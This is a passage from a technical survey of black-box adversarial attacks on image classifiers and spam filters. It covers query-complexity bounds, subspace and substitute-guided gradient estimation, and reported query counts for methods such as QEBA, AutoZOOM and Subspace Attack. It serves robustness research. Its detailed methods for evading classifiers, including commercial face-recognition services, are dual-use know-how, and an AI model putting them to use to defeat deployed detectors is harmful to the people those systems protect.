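rounds. If $C^-$ is 100 times $C^+$ and the attacker accepts a cost 10 per cent above the minimum, $\ell$ is 6. With 784 features, the attack takes at most 9,408 label queries. A refined version that searches deeply along one direction before it tries the others lowers the worst case from order $\ell d$ to order $\ell+\sqrt{\ell}\,d$. The saving is modest in practice. At a precision of 0.1 per cent, $\ell$ is 13, and the refinement reduces the maximum from 13 to about 9 queries per direction.

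Nelson and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least $d$ queries in the worst case. With fewer queries, some direction remains unexplored, and the boundary might pass much closer to the attacker's message in that direction. The number of queries needed for evasion is therefore close to linear in $d$ here, even when the attacker sees only labels.

The result changes completely when the attacker measures cost by Euclidean length. The detected region is still convex, but any method now needs at least

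$$\left(\frac{(1+\eta)^2}{(1+\eta)^2-1}\right)^{(d-2)/2}$$

queries in the worst case. For 784 features and a cost within a factor of two of the minimum, that is about $10^{49}$.

For example, a filter might detect every message inside a ball centred on the attacker's message, except those in a slice cut off a little less than half a radius from the centre. The smallest change that evades this filter crosses the flat face left by the cut, and it is less than half the size of any change that crosses the round surface. To find the face, the attacker has to query in a direction within about 60 degrees of the shortest path to it, and when there are many inputs, a random direction almost never falls in that range. Following the boundary doesn't help, because every point on the round part is equally far from the centre.

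An attacker who sees only labels may find an evasion quickly and still be unable to get close to the smallest one. Trying both directions along each of the $d$ features guarantees a change whose Euclidean length is within a factor of about $\sqrt d$ (28 for digit images) of the minimum. If the change is measured by its largest component instead, the guaranteed factor is $d$, and getting within any fixed factor below two takes exponentially many queries in the worst case.

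If the *undetected* region is convex instead, Nelson and colleagues use a random walk through it to find an evasion that changes the input nearly as little as possible under any of these measures. This takes on the order of $d^5$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 784 features, $d^5$ is about $3\times10^{14}$, so a polynomial number of queries can still be too many to make in practice.

The theorems assume the attacker can query any combination of features, but a real spammer has to write a message that produces that combination. A neural network's classes also rarely form convex regions. The ball with a missing slice is still relevant to boundary attacks such as HopSkipJump, because it shows how they can stop at a point that is only locally the closest.

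### The cost for a well-informed attacker

These lower limits assume the classifier is as hard to attack as possible. Real classifiers are produced by familiar learning algorithms from particular kinds of data, and an attacker may know a lot about both. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, ask how many queries such an attacker still needs.

They consider two-class problems in which the true class $h(x)$ of every input is certain. Let $f$ be the trained classifier and $X$ a random input. The most damage an attacker with full access can do with perturbations of Euclidean length up to $\varepsilon$ is

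$$A^*(f)=\Pr\big[\text{some }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\text{ gives }f(X+\delta)\ne h(X)\big].$$

The attacker sends at most $q$ label queries and then has to commit to a rule $p$ that moves every possible input by at most $\varepsilon$. The damage is $A(f,p)=\Pr[f(p(X))\ne h(X)]$. The *query complexity* is the smallest $q$ for which some attacker achieves

$$A(f,p)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,A^*(f)$$

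with probability at least 0.99 over the choice of training set. This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true classes and the learning algorithm. They don't know the training set.

Głuch and Urbanke based the definition on Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack. The attacker therefore makes one set of queries for all inputs, and the size of that set isn't comparable with the per-image query counts for NES or Square Attack.

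The question only makes sense if the training set is secret. If the attacker knew it and the learning algorithm were deterministic, they could run the algorithm and obtain an identical classifier. They could then use their copy to look for the best perturbation of every input, without sending any queries. If the algorithm uses random numbers, for instance to set a network's starting weights, those numbers are part of the secret too.

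### Unpredictable boundaries

The main theorem turns uncertainty about the decision boundary into a minimum number of queries. Each label has two possible values, so $q$ queries can produce at most $2^q$ different sequences of answers, and the attacker can end up with at most $2^q$ different rules. Suppose that no single rule does enough damage to more than a fraction $\pi$ of the classifiers that training might produce, weighted by their probability. Then $2^q$ rules can cover at most a fraction $2^q\pi$, and an attacker who succeeds with probability 0.99 needs

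$$q\ \ge\ \log_2\frac{0.99}{\pi}.$$

If each rule works on only one in a million classifiers, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. To prove that the number of queries grows in proportion to $d$, we have to show that $\pi$ shrinks exponentially with $d$. Głuch and Urbanke describe this in terms of entropy, which measures how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who doesn't know the training set. The argument is based on one bit per answer, so it doesn't limit an attacker who sees precise scores.

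The first application has only two inputs. The two classes lie on parallel lines a distance $z$ apart, with an average of one training example per unit of length, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the class of the closest example. Suppose the attacker moves an input on one line towards the other by $z/10$, so that it is $0.9z$ from the opposite line. If the input is in the middle of a gap of length $l$ between examples on its own line, its distance to the closest of them is $\sqrt{(l/2)^2+(z/10)^2}$, which exceeds $0.9z$ when $l$ is more than about $1.79z$. The classifier can therefore be wrong in these long gaps if the other line has an example nearly opposite the input.

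These gaps fall at random, and finding one doesn't help the attacker locate distant ones. Głuch and Urbanke prove that the attacker needs a number of queries on the order of the number of training examples. A straight-line classifier trained on the same data would take far fewer queries to attack, because two binary searches locate the line regardless of the number of examples. Both classifiers have only two inputs, so an attack can require many queries even in low dimensions.

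### Errors on concentric spheres

The other application does depend on $d$. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in $d$ dimensions. The classifier is a quadratic neural network, which has one hidden layer that squares its values, so the decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues trained such a network on a million examples in 500 dimensions. Its estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$, but perturbations of length 0.18 could still fool it on about half of all inputs.

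Głuch and Urbanke replace the network's errors with a simpler pattern, a single round cap that covers 1 per cent of one of the two spheres. The attacker knows the cap's size but not its direction. The attacker can perturb an input by at most about $2.3/\sqrt d$, which is just enough to move it from the equator to the cap's edge if the cap's centre is taken as the pole.

Głuch and Urbanke propose a simple attack in which the attacker queries random points on both spheres and averages the ones that the target misclassifies. Each of these points has a small component towards the centre of the cap and is otherwise random, so averaging preserves that component and shrinks the random part. The attacker then moves every input in the direction of the average. They prove that on the order of $d$ queries are enough to do half of the maximum possible damage.

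By a rough calculation, half of the damage requires a cosine of about 0.71 with the cap's direction, which takes about $d/7$ misclassified points. Since only 1 per cent of the points on the affected sphere are misclassified, the attacker needs about $14d$ queries on each sphere, or about 14,000 in total for 500 dimensions. As in the $q/d$ formula, the number of queries grows with $d$ because each useful answer contributes a small component in the right direction and a much larger random one.

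The lower limits need more caution, since Głuch and Urbanke prove some for a stronger requirement than half of the best damage and leave others as conjectures:

| Errors of the target | Number of queries | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, two lines | At least order $m$ | Proved if the attacker must do more than three quarters of the best damage |
| One random cap | At least order $d$ | Proved if the attacker must do nearly all of the best damage |
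| One random cap | Order $d$ is enough | Proved for half of the best damage |
| Several independent random caps | At least order $d$ | Follows from an unproved conjecture |
| Quadratic network with a constant error rate | At least order $d$ | Conjectured |
| Quadratic network | Order $d^2$ is enough | Suggested by counting parameters |

A lower limit on queries is a weaker result if it applies only to an attacker who must do nearly all of the possible damage, because an attacker content with half might need fewer. Extending the result from caps to the network assumes that the network's errors are at least as unpredictable as a random cap. The $d^2$ figure comes from the roughly $d^2$ numbers that describe an ellipsoid's shape and orientation, but nobody has shown that an attacker can recover them from that many labels.

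### Accuracy and added randomness

Głuch and Urbanke also prove that accurate classifiers can be harder to attack by query. Let $\delta_0$ be the error rate and $\eta_0$ the share of inputs that a full-access attacker can fool. If no input near the data is more than $C$ times as likely as $\delta_0$ to fall among the errors of a newly trained classifier, then the query complexity is at least

$$\log_2\frac{\eta_0}{3C\delta_0}.$$

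A rule that the attacker fixes in advance can hit such scattered errors only by luck. However, the guaranteed minimum number of queries is small because it depends on a logarithm. With an error rate of $10^{-20}$, half of all inputs open to attack and $C=1$, the minimum is 64 queries. It is about 5 for a classifier with a 1 per cent error rate that a full-access attacker can always fool.

Ordinary neural networks probably don't meet the condition with a small $C$ anyway. Adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different data, which wouldn't happen if errors under perturbation fell in unpredictable places with each training run. Szegedy and colleagues' enlarged perturbations did close to half of the greatest possible damage to a second MNIST network without any queries, and a transfer attack that reliably reached half would make the query complexity zero.

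A defender can add unpredictability deliberately. Głuch and Urbanke restate an earlier result of theirs as a defence that works with any two-class classifier. It combines randomised smoothing with a random division of the input space, which the attacker doesn't know. The defence at most doubles the error rate. If the classes are a distance $s$ apart, it guarantees a query complexity of at least order

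$$\frac{s}{\sqrt d\,\varepsilon}.$$

The guarantee gets weaker as the number of inputs grows. If we ignore the unknown constant, the guarantee for digit images covers 100 queries only if the perturbation is no longer than $s/2{,}800$, and it covers just one query if the perturbation's length is $s/28$.

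## Does a larger image always cost more queries?

Measuring a gradient to a given accuracy takes more queries on a larger image. But if the limit is on how much each component can change, an attacker can change a larger image more in total, so a less accurate gradient may be enough. In a simple model the two effects cancel exactly, so the larger image takes no more queries.

### How accurate the gradient has to be

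Suppose the target is linear and its decision boundary lies at distance $r$ from the original image, measured along the gradient. A perturbation of length $E$ whose cosine with the gradient is $R$ moves the image a distance $RE$ towards the boundary. It succeeds if $RE\ge r$, so the attacker needs a cosine of only $r/E$. Measuring the slope in $q$ random directions gives a squared cosine of about $q/d$, so the attacker needs about

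$$q\approx d\left(\frac{r}{E}\right)^2$$

directions. If the budget caps the total length $E$, this number grows in proportion to $d$. If the budget instead lets each component change by at most $g$, the longest possible perturbation has length $E=g\sqrt d$, and

$$q\approx d\cdot\frac{r^2}{g^2d}=\left(\frac{r}{g}\right)^2 .$$

The number of queries no longer depends on the input dimension, and so not on the size of the image. With $r=1$ and $g=0.05$, the attacker needs about 400 directions, or 800 queries at two per direction.

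| Input dimension | Longest perturbation at 0.05 per component | Cosine needed | Directions needed | Directions needed if the total length is at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 400 | 31 |
| 3,072 | 2.8 | 0.36 | 400 | 123 |
| 150,528 | 19.4 | 0.05 | 400 | 6,021 |

This illustration ignores constants and curvature. For example, to use the whole per-component budget, the attacker has to take the sign of the estimated gradient, which lowers the cosine by about a fifth and raises the query count from 400 to about 630. A real network's gradient also changes direction as the attacker alters the image, so one measurement at the start may not be enough.

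Square Attack's results on Inception v3 allow a rough check. A budget of 0.05 per component permits a length of 25.9 on those pictures. Reducing the permitted length to 5 should multiply the number of queries by about 27. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the median number of queries rose 16-fold, from 24 to 385. Square Attack doesn't estimate gradients, so the two figures need not agree exactly, but the budget matters about as much as the calculation suggests.

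The calculation also assumes that $r$ stays the same as images get larger, and only measurements can show whether it does.

### Whether the boundary stays at the same distance

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained classifiers on the same high-resolution pictures shrunk to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, which gives between 12,288 and 480,000 input values per image. The three tasks were naming the food in a photograph, identifying vegetable seeds, and telling which of ten image generators had made a picture. For each task and size, the researchers trained three convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) and a classifier built on CLIP. Each had an undefended version, an adversarially trained version, a version that applied JPEG compression to the image first, and a version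 that applied a denoiser first, for a total of 192 classifiers.

In these attacks, the attacker had full access to the classifier instead of relying on queries, and followed the exact gradient in small steps until the classifier made a mistake. This gives an estimate of $r$. For each classifier, the researchers report the mean squared error (the average squared change per component) that was enough to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly.

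They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as images grow. For the most robust classifier at each size, the error needed fell about sixfold on food and more than twentyfold on generated pictures between the smallest and the largest images. But this measure divides by the number of components, which rose 39-fold. If the total distance had stayed the same, the error would have fallen 39-fold too. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and three colours per pixel, the total distance is

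$$r=\sqrt{d\times\text{mean squared error}} .$$

The table converts the results for four of the classifiers. Its last column applies the formula $(r/g)^2$ with $g=0.05$.

| Classifier | $r$ at 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 | Directions needed, 64 to 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, MobileNet | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 61 to 86 |
| Food, ResNet-50 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 66 to 330 |
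| Food, ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 | 1,550 to 10,900 |
| Image generators, ResNet-50 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 34 to 10 |

The distance is therefore not fixed. Between the smallest and largest images, it grew for all twelve convolutional food classifiers. On the generator task it grew for the four EfficientNets, but shrank or stayed the same for the eight other convolutional networks. Telling generators apart probably depends on faint, fine detail that disappears when a picture is shrunk, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that classifiers relying on weak cues lose the most robustness at high resolution. (The CLIP classifiers are a poor test, because they resize every picture to 224 pixels a side before processing it.)

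For the four classifiers in the table, the 39-fold increase in inputs multiplies the predicted number of directions by between 0.3 and 7 when the budget is per component, and by between 12 and 270 when the budget is a fixed total length. Attacking a larger image can therefore take fewer queries with a per-component budget, but usually takes many more with a fixed total length.

These predictions have the same weaknesses as the linear model. The measured distance may also exceed the true distance, because a better attack might have found a closer point on the boundary. Classifiers trained on larger images were usually more accurate, so image size was not the only difference between them.

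The study also measured how much more an image must change to force a particular wrong answer. Averaged over the possible target classes, the mean squared error had to be 2.2 to 3.9 times as large as when any wrong answer would do, and for the hardest class 3.0 to 6.5 times. Because $(r/g)^2$ is proportional to the mean squared error, the number of directions should rise by the same factors. These factors fell as images grew for food and seeds, but showed no clear trend for generated pictures.

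### Why geometry alone does not settle it

A well-known line of theory predicts that $r$ should stay small in any number of dimensions. It relies on *concentration of measure*: in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills half of the space. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues applied this to images, treated as points in a cube with sides of length 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube, and let $U$ be the highest density that images of this class reach anywhere. The share of them that the classifier either gets wrong already or would get wrong after a change of length $\varepsilon$ is at least

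$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula. If images were spread evenly over the cube, $U$ would be 1, and a change of length 1 would fool any classifier on more than 99 per cent of them.

Real images are far from evenly spread. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew the tightest box they could around each class's images, with its sides along the directions in which those images vary, and calculated its volume. For the seed photographs at 96 pixels a side, the average volume was about $e^{-2.91d}$, where $d$ is 27,648. The density inside a box of that volume must reach at least $e^{2.91d}$ somewhere, and the theorem then guarantees an adversarial example only for changes longer than about 160. That guarantee is almost no use, because the longest possible change, the cube's diagonal, is 166.

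To get enough images for this calculation, the researchers made about a hundred altered copies of each of 300 photographs per class. A real class is more varied than that, so the boxes are probably too small. But their volume shrank faster than exponentially as the images grew, for every class in all three tasks, and only an enormous correction would make the theorem hold.

Tightly packed classes make a robust classifier possible in principle if they are also far enough apart, but nobody can check that directly for real images. The trained networks were vulnerable anyway. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the space, the data or the design of the networks.

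### Searching in fewer dimensions

An attacker cannot choose the size of the target's input, but can choose which directions to try. Suppose they draw all their directions from a subspace with $d'$ dimensions, and that the part of the gradient lying in this subspace has a fraction $\rho$ of the gradient's full length. Measuring $q$ directions then gives a cosine of about

$$R\approx\rho\sqrt{\frac{q}{d'}},$$

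instead of $\sqrt{q/d}$. The attack costs as much as a search of the whole space would if the image had only $d'/\rho^2$ inputs. This number is the attack's *effective dimension*.

A random subspace doesn't help, because on average it contains a share $\rho^2=d'/d$ of the gradient's squared length, which makes $d'/\rho^2$ equal to $d$ again. To do better, the attacker has to know something about where the gradient lies.

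Searching in a subspace also keeps the cosine from exceeding $\rho$, however many queries the attacker sends. In the linear model, the nearest adversarial example inside the subspace is at distance $r/\rho$ instead of $r$, and the search fails if that distance exceeds the perturbation limit. This may be why ZOO could not fool Inception v3 on the bagel picture when it searched at 32 by 32 pixels, and why SimBA never succeeded on some pictures when it searched with wave patterns.

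*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of the cosine formula for attackers who see only labels. Near the boundary, a label shows the sign of the slope in a direction but not its size. Having only the sign lowers the cosine by only about a fifth, as long as the probes are small enough for the boundary to look flat.

### Enlarged noise and smooth patterns

QEBA is HopSkipJump with a different choice of random directions. It offers three subspaces, each with 9,408 dimensions out of 150,528:

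- Noise at 56 by 56 pixels, enlarged to 224 by 224 by blending neighbouring values. This works if neighbouring pixels have similar slopes.
- Combinations of the smoothest wave patterns, a quarter of the available frequencies in each direction.
- The main directions in which the gradients of five other networks vary, calculated from 280,000 ImageNet pictures.

Li and colleagues report that a subspace of this size can contain half of the gradient's length. The effective dimension is then $9{,}408/0.5^2$, or 37,632, a quarter of the original. With 100 directions, the expected cosine rises from 0.02 to 0.04. (The paper says 0.06, which is more than its own formula gives.)

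They tested the attack on a ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures, each made up of a starting picture and an original. The table gives the share of pairs for which the attack came close enough to the original under each of two distance limits, which correspond to total lengths of about 12.3 and 3.9.

| Queries | Limit | HopSkipJump | Enlarged noise | Smooth waves | Other networks' gradients |
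|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 12.3 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 12.3 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 12.3 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 3.9 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

At the stricter limit, enlarged noise did about as well with 10,000 queries as HopSkipJump did with 20,000. This roughly twofold reduction is smaller than the fourfold reduction expected from the effective dimension. With 50 pairs, a difference of a few points between the three subspaces is not meaningful, and the elaborate third subspace did no better than the two that need no data.

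These tests used unrounded pixel values, which an ordinary image file cannot store. So when Li and colleagues attacked two commercial face-recognition services, they rounded each probe and used the rounded change in the estimate. QEBA again produced images closer to the original than HopSkipJump did, but Li and colleagues show only one pair of images for each service.

Enlarged noise also helps against robust classifiers. *Hard-label Manifolds* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that it improved query efficiency by up to 28 per cent for HopSkipJump and up to 76 per cent for Sign-OPT, another label attack. The resulting pictures were also closer to natural images by a standard statistical measure. The researchers attribute this to the coarse search, which changes large-scale features instead of individual pixels.

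### AutoZOOM's autoencoder

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, let a neural network choose the subspace. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from them. The attacker trains one on unlabelled pictures without querying the target, then discards the encoder. To attack a picture $x$, they search for a short list $\delta'$ such that

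$$x+D(\delta')$$

fools the target, where $D$ is the decoder. The alternative is to replace $D$ with simple enlargement.

At each step, AutoZOOM measures the slope in a single random direction and changes the image accordingly. Once it has fooled the target, it measures more directions per step to make the perturbation smaller. For targeted attacks on Inception v3, ZOO needed an average of 2.2 million queries and succeeded 76 per cent of the time, while AutoZOOM needed an average of 13,525 and always succeeded.

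Tu and colleagues made ZOO search the same 3,072 dimensions, so fewer dimensions cannot explain that difference. The saving came from moving all components at once instead of estimating them one by one, and perhaps partly from accepting a larger perturbation at the first success. To isolate the effect of dimension, they ran AutoZOOM with and without the autoencoder. Reducing the dimension saved 35 to 40 per cent of the queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at least 95 per cent on ImageNet, where the full-size search did not succeed within 200,000 queries.

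On CIFAR-10 the search used a sixteenth of the original dimensions, so a 40 per cent reduction in queries is small. If the cosine formula applied, the subspace would contain only about a third of the gradient's length. The formula is only a rough guide here, because a decoder's outputs do not form a true subspace.

Plain enlargement did nearly as well as the autoencoder on ImageNet, with 14,229 queries compared with 13,525. On CIFAR-10 the autoencoder took fewer than half as many queries, but Tu and colleagues had trained it on other pictures from the same test set. They recommend enlargement for most purposes because it needs no training. When Garcia and colleagues used an autoencoder in label attacks, the adversarial pictures resembled the originals less.

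The figures for plain enlargement also bear directly on whether larger images cost more.

| Images | Input dimension | Dimensions searched | Mean queries, any wrong class | Mean queries, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 196 | 99 | 612 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 192 | 86 | 624 |
| ImageNet | 268,203 | 3,072 | 1,695 | 14,229 |

Attacking a CIFAR-10 image took about as many queries as attacking an image of a digit, although the CIFAR-10 image has four times as many inputs. An ImageNet image has 87 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image and took about 20 times as many queries. That is close to the 16-fold difference in the number of dimensions searched, but the match may be partly luck, because the classifiers and perturbation sizes differ.

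### The span of unlabelled photographs

*Spanning attack* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds the subspace from 1,000 ordinary, unlabelled photographs. The attacker treats each photograph as a vector and searches only among weighted sums of these vectors. This reduces the search from 150,528 dimensions to at most 1,000.

The idea comes from two simple classifiers whose smallest adversarial perturbation is always a weighted sum of training inputs. A linear support vector machine's weight vector is such a sum, and the shortest path across the decision boundary follows that vector. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the attacker has to cross planes halfway between pairs of training examples, and the shortest path across such a plane follows the difference between the two examples. No such proof exists for neural networks, and the attacker's photographs are not the training data, so the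 method needed experimental support.

On a ResNet-50, the subspace cut the mean number of queries for a score attack from 590 to 330, while the success rate rose from 97.1 to 99.1 per cent. For Sign-OPT, the mean fell from 2,392 to 1,053 and the success rate rose from 97 to 100 per cent. The Boundary Attack had a smaller reduction in queries, about a quarter, but its success rate rose from 72 to 88 per cent. Results on two other networks were similar. Wang and colleagues used a perturbation budget of length 12.3, set in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so it behaves like a budget per component.

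The number of dimensions fell 150-fold, but the number of queries fell only by about half. By the cosine formula, the span of the photographs would contain about 11 per cent of the gradient's length, compared with 8 per cent for a random subspace of the same size. The nearest adversarial example in the subspace would therefore be about nine times as far away as the nearest one overall. A perturbation of length 12.3 can still reach it for an undefended network whose boundary is less than 1 away, but a perturbation kept within a tight budget could not. The attack would probably also do badly against an adversarially trained classifier.

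Experiments with other subspaces support this account. When the attacker replaced the photographs with random noise, the mean rose to 654 queries, slightly more than when searching all the dimensions. Photographs from Flickr8k worked as well as those from ImageNet, as did photographs from only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. About 400 photographs were enough for the attack to need fewer queries than the full search. The attacker therefore needs natural images, but they need not closely resemble the target's training data.

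The directions in which the photographs vary least were the most useful. The attack needed a median of 154 queries when it used the 800 least variable directions and 205 when it used the 800 most variable. Wang and colleagues think this is because adversarial perturbations tend to point away from natural images. Garcia and colleagues found that an efficient search stays close to natural images, which suggests the opposite, though they studied different attacks and measured closeness differently.

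### Bayesian optimisation in the full space

An attacker can also use fewer queries by learning more from each answer. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the answers so far. The model predicts the loss at points the attacker has not queried, with an uncertainty for each prediction. Differentiating the predicted loss gives an estimate of the gradient, with its own uncertainty.

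Many versions for high-dimensional problems also search a subspace. Suwandi and Yin (2026), in *GRAPE*, argue that these can do badly when the attacker guesses wrong about which directions matter, so their method keeps every dimension and searches only near the current point. It works in two stages:

1. It sends five queries, each at the point that the model expects to reduce its uncertainty about the gradient the most.
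2. It takes up to 30 steps, each in the direction with the largest expected fall in the loss, assuming that the loss falls at all.

Earlier methods chose the direction most likely to lower the loss, which can favour gains that are very likely but tiny. Two directions may each have a 97.7 per cent chance of lowering the loss even though the expected fall is ten times as large for one as for the other.

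GRAPE fooled an MNIST classifier after an average of 216 queries and a CIFAR-10 classifier after 341. Random search took 1,971 and 3,222 queries, and the best competing Bayesian method took 719 and 1,123. Suwandi and Yin give the CIFAR-10 input dimension as 1,024, a third of the usual figure, so the attack may have searched a subspace there after all, either by ignoring colour or by changing all three colours together.

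The savings are large relative to other Bayesian methods, but the comparison leaves out the strongest query attacks. GRAPE could change each component by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. In 2026 tests by Javeri and colleagues, Square Attack fooled the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with a mean of 112 queries and a quarter of the allowed change per component.

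## How many queries does a substitute save?

A substitute gives the attacker an estimate of the target's gradient before the attacker sends any queries. Measuring the slope in $q$ random directions gives a squared cosine of about $q/d$. If the gradient alignment between the substitute and the target is $a$, the squared cosine is $a^2$, so the substitute's gradient is worth

$$q=a^2d$$

random directions.

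| Alignment | $d=784$ | $d=3{,}072$ | $d=150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 31 | 1,505 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 276 | 13,548 |

At one query per direction, a substitute with an alignment of 0.1 replaces about 1,500 queries on an ImageNet picture but only 8 on a digit. If the attacker already searches a well-chosen subspace, the effective dimension takes the place of $d$. QEBA's subspaces have 9,408 dimensions but contain only about half of the gradient's length, so their effective dimension is $9{,}408/0.5^2$, or about 37,600. For an attacker already searching those subspaces, the same substitute replaces only about 376 queries.

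### When a substitute is worth nothing

A substitute is no better than a single random direction when the magnitude of its alignment is below about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.036 for digits and 0.0026 for ImageNet pictures. A strongly negative alignment is still useful, because the attacker can measure the slope along the substitute's gradient and reverse the direction if the sign is wrong.

The attacker can't calculate $a$ directly, but Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, estimate it with about a dozen queries. Let $v$ be the substitute's gradient scaled to length 1 and $g$ the target's gradient. One extra query gives the slope $g^\top v$. The attacker then measures the slope in $S$ random directions $w_s$ of length 1. The squared slope in such a direction averages $\|g\|_2^2/d$, so

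$$\|g\|_2\approx\sqrt{\frac dS\sum_{s=1}^{S}(g^\top w_s)^2},\qquad a=\frac{g^\top v}{\|g\|_2}.$$

Ten directions are enough because the attacker needs only the gradient's length, which is a single number. The estimated length is typically off by about 22 per cent, which changes the estimate of $a$ by a similar proportion, too little to make a useless substitute look like a good one.

The attacker can also combine the substitute with random directions without first estimating $a$. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, measure the slope along $v$ and along $q$ random directions at right angles to it, then add the results. The expected squared cosine is

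$$a^2+\frac{q}{d-1}\,(1-a^2).$$

The squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is never lower than $q/d$, so a useless substitute adds only one query per step. For smooth convex functions, the bound on the number of steps is inversely proportional to this squared cosine. With 50 random directions on an ImageNet picture, a substitute with an alignment of 0.1 raises the squared cosine from 0.00033 to 0.0103, which should make the search about 31 times faster. An attacker without a substitute can use the previous step's gradient estimate as $v$ instead.

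### Searching near the substitute's gradient

The 2019 method, called the prior-guided random gradient-free method, draws directions that lean towards the substitute's gradient:

$$u_i=\sqrt\lambda\,v+\sqrt{1-\lambda}\,r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is a random direction at right angles to $v$. The best $\lambda$ is 0 when $a^2\le1/(d+2q-2)$, so the attacker ignores the substitute. It is 1 when $a^2\ge(2q-1)/(d+2q-2)$, in which case the attacker follows the substitute's gradient and sends no queries to estimate the target's. With 50 directions on an ImageNet picture, this happens at an alignment of only 0.026. The cutoff is low because 50 random directions alone give a cosine of just 0.018.

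The table gives success rates and mean queries per success for untargeted attacks in 2019. The substitute was a ResNet-152, and the limit was 10,000 queries. For "coarse noise", the attacker drew random directions at 50 by 50 pixels and enlarged them.

| Target | Random directions | With substitute | Coarse noise | Coarse noise with substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 97.7%, 1,309 | 98.1%, 745 | 99.1%, 910 | 99.1%, 649 |
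| VGG-16 | 99.8%, 749 | 99.6%, 331 | 100%, 372 | 99.8%, 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 99.6%, 673 | 99.6%, 265 | 99.7%, 429 | 99.6%, 232 |

The substitute saved 43 to 61 per cent of the queries in the full space and 29 to 46 per cent with coarse noise, as one would expect if coarse noise lowers the effective dimension. These savings are far below the 31-fold gain in the convex example. One reason is that the alignment falls during the attack, so the substitute helps most in the first steps. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5 instead of adjusted to the measured alignment, the substitute saved only 5 to 15 per cent.

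A substitute can also be useless against a defended target. Ma, Chen and Yong (2020), in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, ran the same method against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, using an ordinary network as the substitute. The success rate was 22.4 per cent with or without the substitute, and using it raised the mean number of queries from 973 to 1,158. By contrast, the 2019 study found that a substitute raised the success rate from 19.5 to 60.4 per cent against a defence that randomly alters each input. The random changes probably obscure the small differences in score that a query attack measures, but they don't affect the substitute's gradient.

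### When the target returns only labels

It is harder to combine a substitute with queries when the target returns only labels. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, look for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest to the original picture. A single query shows whether a small change of direction brings the boundary closer, but not by how much. If the attacker tests the substitute's gradient along with $q-1$ random directions and gives each answer equal weight, the expected cosine is about

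$$\frac1{\sqrt q}\left[\,|a|+(q-1)\sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}\,\right].$$

Here $a$ is the alignment between the two models' gradients of the distance to the boundary. With 200 directions on an ImageNet picture, a substitute with an alignment of 0.1 raises the cosine only from 0.029 to 0.036, so the attacker would do better to follow the substitute's gradient alone. Equal weights make poor use of the substitute because the slope along its gradient is much steeper than along the other directions, and the sign of a slope doesn't indicate its steepness. A second version of the attack therefore uses slightly more queries to weight each substitute by its quality. Ma and colleagues report better query efficiency than 11 earlier attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

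### Searching among several substitutes' gradients

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) replaces the random directions entirely with gradients from several substitutes. When these gradients are at right angles, the squares of their cosines with the target's gradient add up. If ten substitutes each had a cosine of 0.1, some combination of their gradients would have a cosine of 0.32, as good as about 15,000 random directions on an ImageNet picture. Liu and colleagues found that different networks' gradients are nearly at right angles.

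At each step the attack picks one substitute at random and computes its gradient with some of its units switched off. It then sends two queries to decide how far to adjust the running estimate along that gradient. Switching off different units produces different gradients, which widens the search.

Against Inception v3, with each component allowed to change by at most 0.05, this cut the bandit attack's mean number of queries from 887 to 462 and its failure rate from 4.2 to 1.1 per cent. It helped less when the attacker wanted a particular wrong class, reducing the mean number of queries by 13 to 28 per cent on three CIFAR-10 classifiers.

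The savings depended heavily on the substitutes' training data. The table shows untargeted attacks on one CIFAR-10 classifier at a budget of 8/255.

| Substitutes' training data | Mean queries | Median queries | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitutes (bandit attack) | 713 | 266 | 1.2% |
| 2,000 separately collected pictures | 392 | 60 | 0.3% |
| Those and 8,000 test pictures | 212 | 22 | 0.3% |
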